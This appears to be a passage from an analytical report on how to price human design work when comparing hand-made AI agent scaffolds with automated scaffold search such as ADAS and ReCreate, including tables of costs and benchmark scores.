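Prompt length may still correlate loosely with writing time when one person writes several similar prompts from scratch. Researchers could test this by logging both for a few engineers, which would take little more effort than counting words. Prompt length also helps estimate deployment cost and roughly how much text a reviewer would have to read.

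### Three prices for an inherited design

Engineers rarely start from scratch. A published scaffold may have taken a team months to build, but the next user can download it in a minute. There are at least three defensible ways to price it, and the results can differ widely. In this invented example, adapting the scaffold takes 6 hours and 2,000 evaluation calls, recreating it would take 400 hours, and running the search above instead would cost $1,512.

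| Price | Amount | Cheaper option | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | published scaffold | Should a team that can use the scaffold unchanged pay for a search? |
| Cost of adapting it | $724 | published scaffold | What would it cost to get the scaffold working on the team's own tasks? |
| Cost of recreating it | $41,600 | search | Could a search have replaced the people who designed it? |

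El and colleagues assign zero design cost to hand-made agents. This is right for a team that only has to decide what to do next, because the original designers' time is spent whether or not the team uses their work. It doesn't support the claim that engineers can design agents more cheaply than a search can, because someone had to design the hand-made agents.

The time engineers spend adapting a published scaffold is the most practical measure, since published scaffolds seldom suit a new task exactly. Hu and colleagues had to reimplement the published techniques in their own software before comparing them with the search. Choosing a scaffold also takes effort. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five leading open-source scaffolds on 300 software issues, all with GPT-4o. The best solved 147 issues and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Repeating this comparison before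 choosing a scaffold would take 1,500 evaluation calls. Published scores can save a team the trouble, but only if its work resembles the benchmark.

The engineer hours needed to recreate a design are the right ones to count when someone asks whether search can take over design work in general, or when a team works in a field where nobody has published a scaffold. They are also the hardest to estimate. A programmer who knows the design of mini-SWE-agent could probably rewrite its 100 or so lines in an afternoon, but working out that so little code is enough could have taken much longer. The estimate should therefore assume a team that doesn't already know the design.

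Published results of searches need the same choice of price, because anyone can download the agents that ADAS found.

### Human work inside a search

People also supply the seed designs that a search starts from, the tasks and correct answers it learns from, the code that scores each attempt, and the search program itself. Sengupta and Wang's HARBOR search started from the log of earlier manual tuning.

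In ADAS, the hand-made agents that the search competes against are also in its starting archive, so the cost of designing them counts on both sides. If recreating them would cost K, the hand-made side costs K and the searched side costs K plus about $300 for the search. The search therefore can't make design cheaper, and only a better score or a lower deployment cost can justify it.

Hu and colleagues also ran the search with an empty archive. This table compares the test scores with those of the best hand-made agent in each subject:

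| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Search with seeds | Search without seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (multilingual maths) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

Removing the seeds lowered the search's reading comprehension score by 5.5 points, though it still did better than every hand-made agent. It raised the maths score by 14.1 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the meta-agent explored more varied approaches without the seeds to narrow its ideas. The changes on MMLU and GPQA are well within the error ranges, and so are the unseeded search's leads over the hand-made agents on those two benchmarks.

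The maths result needs some caution because the error ranges cover only the choice of test questions, not how much the score would change if someone repeated the search. El and colleagues' rerun with seeds averaged about 12 points below the original result on the same benchmark. Their set-up may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large makes it hard to say how much of the 14-point rise came from removing the seeds.

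The experiment also removes only the example agents. The following human work stays in:

- a framework of under 100 lines of code that handles model calls and formats prompts, so the meta-agent has to write only one function for each new agent
- the meta-agent's instructions, which include a list of common coding mistakes that Hu and colleagues collected and found helpful
- a description of each benchmark with a sample question
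- the validation questions, their correct answers and the scoring code

Human work also enters the search less visibly, through the meta-agent's training. Its instructions describe it as well versed in the literature on prompting and agents, and encourage it to take ideas from published papers. GPT-4o's training data very probably included descriptions of chain-of-thought and similar techniques. Starting with an empty archive therefore shows that the search can do without working code for these techniques, but not what it could do if people had never invented them.

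Kumar and colleagues ran a similar comparison. A language model revised each scaffold over several rounds, starting either from a hand-made sequence of steps or from one that a model had written using the same hand-made tools. The average score over eight tasks was 62% with the human sequence and 69% without it. A trip-planning task, with scores of 11% and 100%, accounts for all of that difference. On the other seven tasks, the average was higher with the human sequence, at 69% compared with 65%. An appendix gives 50% instead of 11% for the trip-planning run with the human sequence, which would reduce the overall gap to about two points. As in ADAS, the value of the human starting point seems to depend on the task.

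The researchers' highest average, 76%, came from a search in which a program had also written the tools. The program derived those tools from records of successful runs by the hand-engineered agents, so this version still depended on human work, although it appears to need the least. On medical calculations, producing a new set of tools took about ten minutes and cost $0.30, the price of about ten seconds of a developer's time at $104 an hour. The $0.30 doesn't include the cost of building the hand-made agent whose records the program needed, or of evaluating the 12 variants from which the researchers picked the best.

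Some of this work should be counted on both sides of a comparison. An engineer tuning a scaffold needs development tasks and scoring code, as a search does, so their cost cancels out if both use the same ones. But if the engineer could have managed with a dozen examples and personal judgement, while the search needed hundreds of automatically scored tasks, the extra tasks are a cost of the search. The search program and the meta-agent's instructions count only towards the search, although a team can spread their cost over every search that uses them.

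*ReCreate* is an example of this split. Its meta-agent uses detailed records of an agent's attempts to edit the scaffold. The same search program serves five benchmarks, but people write an adapter for each one to load the tasks, run the agent and score the result. The search also needs a minimal starting scaffold and about 20 development tasks for each set of problems. Hao and colleagues report that optimising a scaffold this way costs 36% to 82% less than with ADAS, but they count only the dollars spent on search, not the work of writing adapters. They call manual scaffold design labour-intensive but don't report how many hours it takes. Their method doesn't change the test environments, because they say that would need "heavy engineering". A team with a new kind of task would have to do that engineering before its first search, though an engineer tuning by hand might need much of it too.
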